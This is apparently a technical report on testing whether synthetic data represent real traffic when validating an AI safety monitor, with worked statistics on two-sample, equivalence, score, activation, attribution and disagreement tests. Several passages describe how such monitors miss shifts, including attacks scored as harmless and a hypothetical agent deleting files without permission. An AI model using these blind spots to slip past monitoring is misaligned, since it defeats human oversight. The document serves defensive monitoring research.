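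A small TV limits how much the monitor's overall error rate can rise. Let E be the set of conversations that the monitor gets wrong. If the correct labels have not changed, Q(E) − P(E) is at most TV, so the error rate rises by at most one percentage point. But only 1% of real conversations are harmful, so the monitor could miss all of them without exceeding that limit.

Even the 9% figure is too high, because the formula assumes that the number of real conversations in the held-out set can vary. If the set contains exactly 500 synthetic and 500 real conversations, the best possible classifier labels all the synthetic ones correctly but recognises only about 5 real ones. It labels the other 495 "synthetic" because conversations like them are slightly more common in the synthetic data. It therefore gets about 505 of 1,000 right, while the binomial test needs at least 527 to reject.

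Counting only the new kind of conversation removes most of this noise. The company fixes a region beforehand, for example all conversations with instructions inside a pasted document, and counts how many synthetic and real held-out conversations fall into it. If P = Q, each conversation in the region is equally likely to be synthetic or real. The probability that all of them are real is about 3% for five conversations and 6% for four, so a test at the 5% level needs five. If the new kind makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 500 real conversations contains at least five of these conversations 56% of the time.

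Adding synthetic conversations greatly increases the test's power in this case, as long as none of them falls in the region. With 2,000 synthetic conversations, the test rejects if at least two real conversations fall in the region, and its power is 96%. With 10,000, one real conversation is enough, and the power is 99%.

The drawback is that the company has to guess the region. Particle physicists face the same choice when they look for an unknown particle among millions of ordinary collisions. They usually train a classifier on simulated examples of the signal they expect. Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests*, point out that such a classifier can miss a different signal. They instead train a classifier to separate simulated background from the experimental data, which is a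 C2ST. On simulated data from the search for the Higgs boson, this was about as powerful as the targeted approach when the targeted classifier had been trained on the right signal, and much more powerful when it had not. They had about 40,000 collisions on each side, though, and only about 15 measurements per collision.

Moving the classifier's cutoff is a compromise between the two approaches. In a simulation by Michel and Näf with a 1% admixture and 10,000 examples from each distribution, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the p-value from 0.65 to 0.0009. Their lower bound on the total variation distance that accounts for the search over cutoffs was 0.0022, well below the true distance but enough to show that the distributions differ.

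None of these tests can detect much rarer behaviours at ordinary sample sizes. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a sample needs about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of containing one instance, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The counting test with equal samples needs five instances, so it needs about 67,000 real transcripts for 80% power. The accuracy test would need about 618 million held-out examples.

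Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability, which may be tiny, that the model produces a given harmful output, then fit a curve to the ten highest values to extrapolate to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution, so it cannot forecast the effect of a kind of query missing from the sample.

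Generating rare examples on purpose is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of sampling transcripts in which a given model shows a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the baseline, which fine-tunes the model on genuine instances and so still requires sampling from the model until some turn up.

### Representations that omit the difference

A classifier that receives only word counts cannot detect a change in word order. Suppose a monitor must catch software agents that act without permission. Every synthetic transcript reads "I asked for permission, then I deleted the files", and every real one reads "I deleted the files, then I asked for permission". Both contain the same words, so the classifier's accuracy at telling synthetic from real is exactly one half on a balanced set, however many transcripts it trains on. The test misses the shift even though the total variation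 distance (TV) is 1, its maximum, and every real agent did what the monitor is supposed to catch.

Comparing average embeddings can also miss a difference. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the conversation mentions a poison, the second is 1 if the user is furious with a relative, and each is 0 otherwise.

| Conversation | Embedding | Share of synthetic data | Share of real data |
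|---|---|---|---|
| Poison only | (1, 0) | 50% | 0% |
| Fury only | (0, 1) | 50% | 0% |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0% | 50% |

The average embedding is (½, ½) in both datasets, so a test that compares averages cannot tell them apart. A logistic regression fitted to unlimited data would give both coordinates a weight of zero, even though the dangerous combination makes up half of the real conversations and never occurs in the synthetic ones. A small neural network could separate the datasets perfectly, because it can learn how the two coordinates combine.

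In practice, a test's power can depend heavily on how the data is represented. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) compares several variants of one test on the same shifts. For one small shift, with 10,000 examples, the variant labelled "raw" had a power of 0.80, while the variant labelled "pre" had a power of 0.03, about what a test achieves when there is no difference. For another shift, "pre" did better, with a power of 1.00 against 0.83 for "raw". A company that doesn't know what the difference will look like should therefore run the test on several representations, including the monitor's own activations. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, it can divide the significance level by the number of representations. With three, each test has to reach a p-value below 1.7%, which reduces its power somewhat.

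### Classifiers that fail to learn the difference

A classifier that is too simple or has too little training data can miss a difference even when it is present in the representation. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) examined both causes using photographs of the retina, with a shift in the share of low-quality images. Replacing the domain classifier with a shallow network noticeably reduced the test's power, while replacing it with a standard network of moderate size (ResNet-18) reduced it only slightly. With 1% of the original training data and 100 test images, the classifier-based test still had a power of 0.72, while two competing tests fell to 0.14 and 0.03. Differences in image quality are probably easy to learn, and a classifier may need far more examples to learn a subtle difference, such as whether a user's stated reason for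 a request is plausible.

When the two samples differ in size, the test can miss a shift even with the most accurate classifier possible. If the company trains on nine synthetic conversations for every real one, that classifier answers "real" only for conversations more than nine times as likely under Q as under P. If no conversation meets that condition, it always answers "synthetic", even when the distributions differ. Michel and Näf show that lowering the cutoff for answering "real" from a probability of one half to the share of real conversations, here 0.1, solves the problem.

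*Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a version of the test for weak classifiers. On photographs altered by blur, swirls or noise, it had the highest power of the tests compared, even as the classifier got worse. It should help when the classifier has learned a little. But neither this test nor any other way of processing the scores can help if they carry no information about where an example came from, as in the case of the deleted files.

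### Synthetic data selected with the same classifier

In a generative adversarial network, a discriminator learns to tell generated examples from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as an implicit two-sample test. Developers of evaluators do something similar when they keep only the synthetic examples that a domain classifier classifies as real. This may well improve the data, but the same classifier can no longer fairly test the gap.

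Suppose a domain classifier uses vocabulary to distinguish synthetic conversations from real ones, and labels 90% of each correctly. The company generates 10,000 conversations and keeps the roughly 1,000 that the classifier labels "real". The classifier mislabels every conversation in this new dataset but still labels 90% of real ones correctly, so its accuracy on an equal mix of the two is 45% and the test does not detect a shift.

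Suppose also that 30% of real users refer to an earlier conversation, and synthetic users never do. A classifier that looks for such references is right about all synthetic conversations and 30% of real ones, for an accuracy of 65%. If the references are unrelated to vocabulary, the selection doesn't change this accuracy. The company has removed only the difference that its first classifier could detect.

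The remedy is to train a new classifier from scratch on the selected data and on real conversations that weren't used to generate or select it. This rules out real conversations that served as examples in the generator's prompt, since the generator may have copied their style, which would make the synthetic data match them better than it matches future traffic. The new classifier should also be of a different type, because a second word-count model would still ignore word order. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a different model as judge for a similar reason.

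Choosing between generators causes a milder form of the problem. If the company tries 20 prompts and keeps the one whose output gives the lowest domain-classifier accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples, the low accuracy is partly due to chance. If all 20 prompts were equally good, the lowest of the 20 accuracies would be about 0.03 below the true value on average. Testing the chosen prompt's output on fresh examples removes this bias.

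### Logs that do not represent the traffic

The test compares synthetic data with whatever the company has stored. If the log retains a conversation x with probability s(x), the stored conversations follow the distribution

Q_s(x) = s(x) · Q(x) / (average of s over all traffic)

and the test compares P with Q_s instead of Q. Collecting more logs does not help, because a larger sample only describes Q_s more precisely. There are several common reasons why s(x) varies from one conversation to another.

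- Privacy filters may delete conversations about health or money from the log, although the monitor has to read them.
- The log may store only the first few thousand tokens of each conversation, so a harmful request further on never reaches the test.
- The log may contain only users who agreed to share their data. If 30% of ordinary users agree but only 3% of those who plan to misuse the service, the share of harmful conversations falls from 1% in the traffic to 0.1% in the log.
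- Some companies store only what the monitor flagged. A new kind of attack that the monitor misses has s(x) = 0, so the test covers everything except the monitor's own misses.

Jones and colleagues note that conversations from a trial before launch can partly close the gap between evaluation and deployment but cannot reflect changes over time. Invited testers may also include few people who want to abuse the service.

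The best protection is to draw a random sample at the point where the monitor reads its input, before anything is deleted or shortened. Where privacy rules forbid storing the text, the company can still record each conversation's length, language and monitor score, and compare the stored conversations with the rest on these measures. A large difference shows that the log is unrepresentative, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since the conversations may differ in ways these measures don't capture.

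### The same conversations with different labels

Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that uses a flu patient's age, general health and similar facts to predict "remission" or "complications". After training, doctors start to count additional outcomes as complications. A monitor faces the same kind of shift when a new usage policy takes effect.

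No test on unlabelled data can detect such a change. To prove this, let D be everything the test receives, which is the synthetic conversations and the unlabelled real ones.

1. If P(x) = Q(x), the distribution of D is the same whatever Q(y|x) is, and so is the probability that the test rejects.
2. One possibility is Q(y|x) = P(y|x), where nothing has changed and the test rejects with probability at most α, so it rejects with probability at most α in every other case too.

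Adding the synthetic labels to D makes no difference, because they do not depend on Q(y|x) either. The test's power therefore never exceeds its significance level, even if the correct label for every real conversation has flipped.

A decomposition that Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) use in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* shows which part of a shift is invisible. In the notation used here, it is

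KL(Q(x, y)‖P(x, y)) = KL(Q(x)‖P(x)) + average over Q of KL(Q(y|x)‖P(y|x))

Unlabelled data provide information only about the first term on the right. Maia Polo and colleagues need labelled deployment examples to test whether the second term is zero. They estimate the distribution of labels for each input, repeatedly replace the real labels with random draws from this estimate, and check whether the real labels fit the synthetic data worse than the random ones do. The false positive rate is close to the intended level only if the estimate is accurate.

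The same obstacle affects attempts to work out the monitor's accuracy directly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even complete knowledge of P(x, y) and Q(x), which is more than any company has, determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on Q only if it also determines Q(y|x). When two possible labellings of the real conversations both fit what we know but disagree about some conversations, we can't tell whether a monitor that follows one of them on those conversations is right or wrong there. Any estimate made without labels for the real conversations therefore rests on an assumption about the shift, and Garg and colleagues conclude that no method works for every kind of shift.

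This can happen without a change of policy. In a synthetic dataset, all harmful conversations might be about weapons and hostile in tone, so that subject and tone predict the label equally well. In real traffic, some conversations have one of these features without the other. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) constructs a geometric example of such a case, in which no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data is enough to determine which of two features to rely on. A domain classifier may well detect that hostile conversations about cooking have appeared, but it can't determine whether they are harmful.

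The problem remains when a method returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Some of these methods guarantee that, for each class, the set contains the correct label with, say, 90% probability. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without deployment labels, a method can guarantee this with usefully small sets only under some restriction on Q(y|x).

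Other researchers have built tests that respond only to harmful shifts. The test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains more models of the same type as the original and checks how much they disagree with it on new inputs. It may miss harmful shifts when that type of model is underspecified, meaning poorly suited to the original task. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its test has low power against one class of harmful shifts. These tests are worth running, but only labelled audits of real traffic can rule out a change in the correct labels.

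### Failing to reject is not evidence of equivalence

Even with a representative log, a good classifier and stable labels, the test may fail to reject only because it has too little data. If the domain classifier is right about 208 of 400 held-out examples, its accuracy is 0.52, with a p-value of 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.57. These data are compatible with no difference, but also with a true accuracy of 0.57, which would mean a TV of at least 0.14.

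*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for showing that two distributions are practically the same. Drug regulators have long used this method to decide whether a generic medicine works like the original. It reverses the usual hypotheses. The company comparing the datasets first states a tolerance, for example a true accuracy of 0.55. The null hypothesis is that the accuracy is at least 0.55, and rejecting it means concluding that the accuracy is lower. The significance level now limits the risk of wrongly declaring the datasets equivalent.

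In practice, the company computes an upper limit for the true accuracy,

â + 1.645 · √( â(1 − â)/n )

where â is the observed accuracy, and declares equivalence if this limit is below the tolerance. For an accuracy of 0.52 on 400 examples, the limit is 0.561, so the company cannot declare equivalence. With 2,000 examples and the same accuracy, the limit is 0.538 and it can. An ordinary test on those 2,000 examples also rejects P = Q, with a p-value of 0.04. The two results don't conflict, because the difference is real but within the tolerance.

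Ruling out a difference takes as much data as detecting it. If P and Q are identical, the company needs about 615 held-out examples for an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.55, and about 15,500 at 0.51. To rule out the new kind of attack that makes up 1% of traffic, it would need a tolerance of 0.505 and about 61,800 examples.

With an untrained judge, an accuracy far below one half also indicates a difference, so the tolerance needs a lower limit as well. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against an accuracy of 0.55 or more and one against 0.45 or less, and declares equivalence only if both reject. Liu and Gandy note that this procedure often has low power.

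This kind of equivalence test bounds the accuracy of one trained classifier, but it doesn't bound TV, because another classifier might be more accurate. In the deleted-files example, the word-count classifier has an accuracy of exactly one half, so with enough data the test passes at any tolerance above one half, even though TV is 1.

Liu and Gandy's own tests bound the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. By the triangle inequality, the true MMD between P and Q is at most the MMD between the two samples, plus the MMD between each sample and the distribution it came from. The last two terms are unknown, but resampling the data gives an estimate of how large they are likely to be. The test declares equivalence if the observed MMD is below the tolerance by more than this amount. A simpler version based on a normal approximation has higher power, but it declared equivalence too often when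 the tolerance was small and in an experiment with images of handwritten digits.

Passing an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel gives a broader guarantee than one about a single classifier, but the test can miss rare events. A new kind of conversation that makes up 1% of traffic changes the MMD by at most about 0.014, so a test with a larger tolerance will miss it, however dangerous those conversations are.

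Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing the smallest tolerance at which the test would have a given power, such as 80%, if the distributions were identical. This is the smallest difference the company's data can reliably rule out, which may be larger than the difference it can safely ignore. If most pairs of conversations are about equally far apart and the kernel's width is set to the median distance, 1,000 conversations from each side give a tolerance of about 0.08. Attacks of an entirely new kind could then make up 5% of the traffic, and the shift would still be within the tolerance.

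No test can provide a useful upper limit on TV itself without further assumptions. Suppose P is uniform over 10²⁰ possible conversations and Q is uniform over a random half of them, so TV is ½. Until some conversation appears twice, the two samples look exactly as they would if P and Q were identical, and repeats become likely only in samples of around ten billion conversations.

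## Detected shifts that do not make the evaluator less accurate

A two-sample test can also reject because of a difference that does not affect the evaluator's accuracy. The company in the running example would then spend time and labels on a monitor that works as well as before, and after a few such alarms it might start ignoring them. Text from a prompted language model is so easy to recognise that the test will nearly always reject. The company therefore needs other ways to find out whether a difference matters.

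### Why synthetic text is easy to recognise

A domain classifier can tell synthetic text from real text by one decisive feature, such as a bullet list in every synthetic conversation, or by combining many weak ones. Suppose the average synthetic conversation differs from the average real one by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent, normally distributed features, such as sentence length, the share of commas, and how often "however" occurs. A classifier that uses only one of these features reaches an accuracy of just 56%. Across all 100 features, the two averages are 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations apart, and the best classifier reaches Φ(1.5), or 93%. With 400 such features, it reaches 99.9%.

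In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on synthetic text retain traces of it. They fine-tuned small language models to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles, and spam. They trained some on real texts and others on texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller models. An auditor who did not know how each classifier had been trained sent it 200 synthetic texts and measured its average confidence in the correct label. Classifiers trained on synthetic text were more confident. With a threshold based on 20 reference classifiers, the auditor identified the type of training data correctly 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

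On real test texts, the classifiers trained on synthetic data performed about as well as those trained on real data. A training set that is easily recognised as synthetic can therefore produce a good evaluator. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because Wu and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the performance was comparable, and for news and spam they had the models paraphrase real texts. The classifiers' scores still differed enough that the auditor could identify those trained only on synthetic data 93% of the time, using the uncertainty of their predictions on 200 real texts. A company that replaces real training data with synthetic data should therefore recalibrate its alarm threshold, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

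### Saturation

Once a domain classifier is almost always right, its accuracy can no longer show which of two synthetic datasets is closer to real data. Suppose one generator differs from real users by 0.35 standard deviations in each of 400 features, and another by 0.5. Over all 400 features, the averages are 7 standard deviations apart for the first generator and 10 for the second, so the first is clearly closer to real users. But the best possible accuracies are 99.98% and 99.99997%. On 1,000 held-out examples, the classifier for the first generator has a 79% chance of making no mistakes, and the one for the second is practically certain to make none, so both would usually score 100%.

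Zhao and colleagues found the same effect. Their small GPT-2 classifier detected both GPT-4's paraphrases and its completions almost perfectly, and the two AUROCs differed by less than one standard error. With a classifier based on word counts, the AUROCs differed by about two standard errors, so the weaker classifier gave better evidence about which generator was closer, at least in vocabulary.

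Saturation also hides improvements. If the company adds a kind of attack that its synthetic data lacked, the monitor may become much better, but the domain classifier can still identify every synthetic conversation by its bullet points. A distance without an upper limit, such as the Fréchet distance, would still distinguish between generators, but it would rank them mostly by style if style accounts for most of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues compared word-count distance with AUROC and showed that such a ranking can mispredict performance.

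### Remedies for saturation

Before comparing the two datasets, the company can match their format by stripping markup and bullet points from both and pairing each synthetic conversation with a real one of about the same length. If a classifier can still tell them apart with close to 100% accuracy, the company looks for further cues to remove, as in the worked example. Once the accuracy has fallen to, say, 80%, it can be used to compare generators, but it reflects only the differences that remain after matching. The monitor still receives the original text, so the company has to test separately whether the removed cues affect the monitor's scores, for example by adding bullet points to real conversations.

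A more restricted representation also lowers the domain classifier's accuracy, because the classifier cannot use information that the representation omits. The best representations for screening out harmless shifts come from the evaluator itself (its activations, its scores, or its reasons for them), because they omit some of the information the evaluator does not use. The tests described below use these representations.

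Comparing real data with real data shows how large a difference is normal. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested several shift detection methods on image datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers generally treat MNIST's standard division into training and test images as random, but the tests detected a difference between the two sets. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless.

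The company can run the same comparison on two months of its own traffic. Suppose a domain classifier separates March from April with an accuracy of 0.58, and labelled samples show that the monitor performed equally well in both months. If the same classifier, with the same number of examples, separates synthetic from real conversations with an accuracy of 0.60, the gap is hardly larger than the ordinary variation in the traffic, whereas an accuracy of 0.99 would indicate a far larger gap. Even gaps of the same size can reflect different changes, since April might differ from March in conversations about holiday plans, while the synthetic data might differ from both months in the attacks it contains.

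### From 50% harmful to 1%

A change in the share of harmful conversations can produce a large, real shift without affecting how the monitor scores any conversation. In the running example, the harmful share falls from 50% to 1%, so a domain classifier can reach 74.5% accuracy just by detecting harm, even if harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in both datasets. About 40 held-out examples are enough to detect this difference with 95% power.

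Suppose the monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A pure label shift leaves both rates unchanged but lowers precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Synthetic data | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the monitor | 92.5% | 95% |

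The monitor's accuracy rises because it is better at recognising harmless conversations than harmful ones, and the traffic now contains more harmless ones. Reviewers would find that 85% of the alarms are false, but a company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the shift had helped.

The change in precision follows from a short formula:

odds that an alarm is correct = (harmful share / harmless share) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

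The second factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18 in both datasets. The first falls from 1 to 1/99, so the odds that an alarm is correct fall from 18:1 to about 2:11. The company can calculate this before launch from a rough guess of the harmful share, without a two-sample test. Making the synthetic conversations more realistic would not change the first factor. To make half of the alarms correct, the company needs a true positive rate 99 times the false positive rate. If the true positive rate stays at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

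### Testing the evaluator's scores

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, compares an evaluator's outputs on the two datasets instead of the inputs. They designed it for label shift. If h is the harmful share, the monitor above flags a share of

0.90h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.85h

of all conversations. If the rates stay fixed, a change in h always changes the flagged share, which is 47.5% on the synthetic data and 5.85% on the traffic. The only exception is a monitor with equal true and false positive rates, whose alarms carry no information about harm.

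The method doesn't require labelling the traffic or training another model. The company runs the monitor on both datasets and compares the scores, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The scores can differ simply because the traffic contains less harm, so the company can first resample the labelled synthetic conversations to make 1% of them harmful, the estimated rate in the traffic. Any remaining difference has another cause, or the 1% estimate is wrong.

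Rabanser and colleagues tried the method on many kinds of shift, although the theory covers only label shift. They used two sets of small images with ten classes each, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They added noise, rotated or enlarged images, removed part of a class, or altered pixels to cause misclassification. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the test images. For the score test, they compared each of the ten class probabilities separately and corrected for the ten comparisons. They trained the domain classifier on half of the images and used the other half for the test. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at the 5% level.

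| Test images | Class probabilities | Predicted class only | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 67% |

Comparing the probabilities worked best overall. The domain classifier did badly with few images, as expected, since it has to learn the difference from half of them, but it partly caught up as the number grew. The second column shows how much information is lost by keeping only the predicted class. A monitor is at a disadvantage compared with these classifiers because it returns one score instead of ten probabilities, and many different changes in the traffic can leave that score unchanged.

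A test with a high detection rate can also raise many alarms that are not useful. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees and evaluated it on photographs of the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. Running the tests on scores therefore reduces the number of alarms about harmless shifts but does not eliminate them.

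Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct shifts that leave a reduced representation unchanged. They speculate that such shifts are extremely unlikely unless somebody creates them on purpose, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attacks. This matters for a safety monitor because people trying to misuse a service look for requests that the monitor scores as harmless.

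### Testing activations

A test on the evaluator's activations can detect some changes that a score test misses. *MAGDiff* (Hensel, Arnal and colleagues, 2023) takes one layer of an image classifier and multiplies each input to the layer by its weights, which gives a matrix for every image. It averages the matrices of the training images in each class, then measures how far a new image's matrix is from each average. With ten classes, this gives ten distances per image, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares these distances between the two datasets. The paper also applies the same test to the ten class probabilities, so the two methods differ only in how they represent each image.

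With 100 images, the test on activations had an average power of 41% across several image collections and kinds of shift, compared with 25% for the test on probabilities. The difference was greatest when the researchers blurred half of the MNIST images. At the strongest blur, the test on activations detected the change in 92% of trials, compared with 5% for the test on probabilities. Using a layer further from the output raised the power further. For label shift, using activations did not improve detection, which makes sense because the class probabilities already summarise what the network has learned about the labels.

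In these figures, every detection counts as a success, whether or not the blur led to more errors. The activations are therefore the better choice for detecting any change in the data. But power alone doesn't show which of the two tests is better for detecting only changes that lead to more errors, because a test used for that purpose should ignore a harmless blur.

### Testing explanations

A third approach compares the reasons for the scores. A feature attribution divides a model's prediction for one input among the input's features. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, mainly uses Shapley values, which add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For a weighted sum of independent features, the attribution of feature j is

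aⱼ · (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is its weight and μⱼ its average in the training data. The test computes these attributions for held-out training data and for new data, trains a domain classifier on them, and uses its AUROC as the measure of the shift.

If a feature has no influence on the prediction, its attribution is always zero, so a test on the attributions doesn't detect a change in that feature. Mougan Navarro checked this with a model of three features whose target depends on only two. Shifting the third by one standard deviation clearly changed the inputs, but neither the predictions nor the attributions changed detectably. A test on the inputs would have flagged this harmless shift.

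Attributions can also reveal changes that do not appear in the scores. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanation Shift* that any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions, because an input's attributions add up to its prediction, apart from a constant. The reverse does not hold. To adapt their example, suppose a monitor adds a score for weapons to a score for hostility. In the synthetic data, the weapons score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the hostility score between 1 and 2. In the traffic, these ranges are swapped. The totals have the same distribution in both datasets, so a test on the totals detects nothing, but the distributions of both attributions have changed completely.

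Whether that alarm is useful depends on the correct labels. In the original example, the correct label is still the sum of the two features, so the model is as accurate as before and the alarm is harmless. If only weapons made a conversation harmful, the attributions and the alarm would be the same, but the model could be failing.

For the linear probes common in AI monitoring, testing attributions may have little advantage over testing activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, and training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. When an activation's weight is nonzero, its attribution is a shifted and rescaled copy of it, and a good domain classifier can undo the rescaling. If every weight is nonzero, the classifier's best possible accuracy is therefore the same on attributions as on activations. In practice, a classifier that penalises large weights will rely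 less on activations that hardly affect the probe, so testing attributions may still suppress some irrelevant differences. The experiments in both works use tables with a limited number of columns, not conversations.

### Testing disagreement

Another approach is to test whether the training data determine the labels of the new inputs. Suppose the company trains a second monitor that does as well as the first on the synthetic data but disagrees with it on much of the traffic. Then the synthetic data alone give no reason to trust either monitor on that traffic. If every attempt to train such a monitor fails, the training data constrain the labels on the traffic too.

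Detectron, the test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turns this idea into an algorithm.

1. Take the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data, and a small unlabelled sample from deployment.
2. Train a new classifier of the same type to give the correct labels on the training data and to contradict f on the deployment sample. With two classes, this means training on the opposite of f's labels there. Each deployment example has a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the sample, so all N together count for less than one training example. Stop early if performance on held-out training data drops by more than 5%.
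3. Set aside the deployment examples on which the new classifier contradicts f, and train another to contradict f on the rest. Repeat until there are five classifiers or no examples are left. The disagreement rate is the share of the sample on which at least one of them contradicts f.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 on 100 random samples of N unseen examples from the training distribution. If the disagreement rate on the deployment sample is higher than on 95% of these, report a harmful shift.

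Step 4 is necessary because a flexible model can learn to disagree with f on a few examples from any source. If training continues too long, the disagreement rate approaches 100% on both kinds of sample, and the test loses power. A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities of f and the new classifiers, computes how uncertain this average is for each example, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the uncertainties between the two kinds of sample.

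Each time Detectron tests a new sample, it has to train several models and needs the original training data, which may conflict with privacy rules. D3M, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids this retraining by using a network whose last layer returns a probability distribution over scores rather than a fixed score.

1. Train the network with this last layer. Its average prediction serves as the deployed classifier.
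2. Draw m examples from held-out training data. For each example, draw K sets of scores from the last layer and turn each into a predicted label. For each k from 1 to K, compute the share of the m examples on which the k-th prediction differs from the average one, and keep the largest of these K shares.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn how large this maximum usually is.
4. In deployment, compute the same maximum for m new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the chosen percentile of the values from step 3.

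Both papers tested their methods on the same three shifts, all of which lower the classifier's performance. The first is from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected slightly differently. The second is between hospitals that stain and photograph tissue samples differently, and the third is between heart patients at different hospitals. The table shows the share of trials in which each test detected the shift with 10 and with 50 deployment examples.

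| Test | Photographs | Tissue samples | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities (black-box shift detection) | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% | 38%, 69% |

On the photographs, the classifier two-sample test detected the harmful shift no better than a test with no information would. That test must learn the difference from a few dozen examples, while Detectron starts from a classifier already trained on the task. The table therefore supports using disagreement tests for small samples. It is weak evidence about a company with thousands of conversations, for which a domain classifier would be much more powerful.

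The comparison also favours D3M over the other tests. D3M's results use a significance level of 10%, while the other tests' results are identical to those in the Detectron paper, which used 5%, and a stricter level makes detection harder. The D3M paper also omits the uncertainty version of Detectron, which was the stronger version with 50 examples. D3M's results vary considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points around the average of 69% for 50 heart patients.

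Because all three shifts are harmful, these experiments show only that the tests detect harm, and a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The D3M paper also includes a shift that did little harm. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to later records in half-year blocks. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other tests. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, its performance fell, and all the tests detected the shift once it was large. Results from one hospital dataset are limited evidence, but this is the right kind of experiment, and a company could repeat it with two periods of traffic in which labelled samples show that its monitor did equally well.

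A company can add D3M's last layer to a probe or a fine-tuned classifier, but not to a prompted judge whose weights it cannot access. Detectron has the same limitation, since it also involves training.

### A monitor that is confidently wrong

Testing a monitor's scores instead of its inputs avoids alarms about typos that do not affect the scores. Such alarms have little use because a monitor can only make new mistakes by giving wrong scores. However, a score test can miss an unfamiliar attack that the monitor scores exactly as it scores ordinary requests, which is a reason to test the inputs.

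Suppose 30% of the company's traffic now comes from other programs, which send requests in JSON, and no synthetic conversation contains JSON. One in 30 JSON requests is harmful, which is 1% of all traffic, and all other conversations are harmless. The monitor learned to recognise harm from the way people phrase their requests, so it gives JSON requests the same low scores as harmless conversations and misses every harmful one.

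The company compares the traffic with its harmless synthetic conversations. The scores have the same distribution in both, so a score test can't detect the shift with any amount of data. A domain classifier that uses the text can label JSON requests "real" and everything else "synthetic". It correctly labels 30% of the real conversations and all of the synthetic ones, for an accuracy of 65%. With about 70 held-out examples, the test has a power of 80%. The test would raise the same alarm in the first weeks after launch, before anyone had sent a harmful JSON request, and so give the company time to extend its training data.

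Detectron would probably detect the JSON requests too. The training data contain none, so a new monitor could flag all of them without losing any accuracy on the training data. It could do this even if every JSON request were harmless, so disagreement between the two monitors shows only that the training data don't determine how to classify these requests, and the original monitor may still be right. D3M might miss the shift because it varies only the last layer. If the earlier layers represent JSON requests much like harmless conversations, most versions of the last layer will give them the same low scores.

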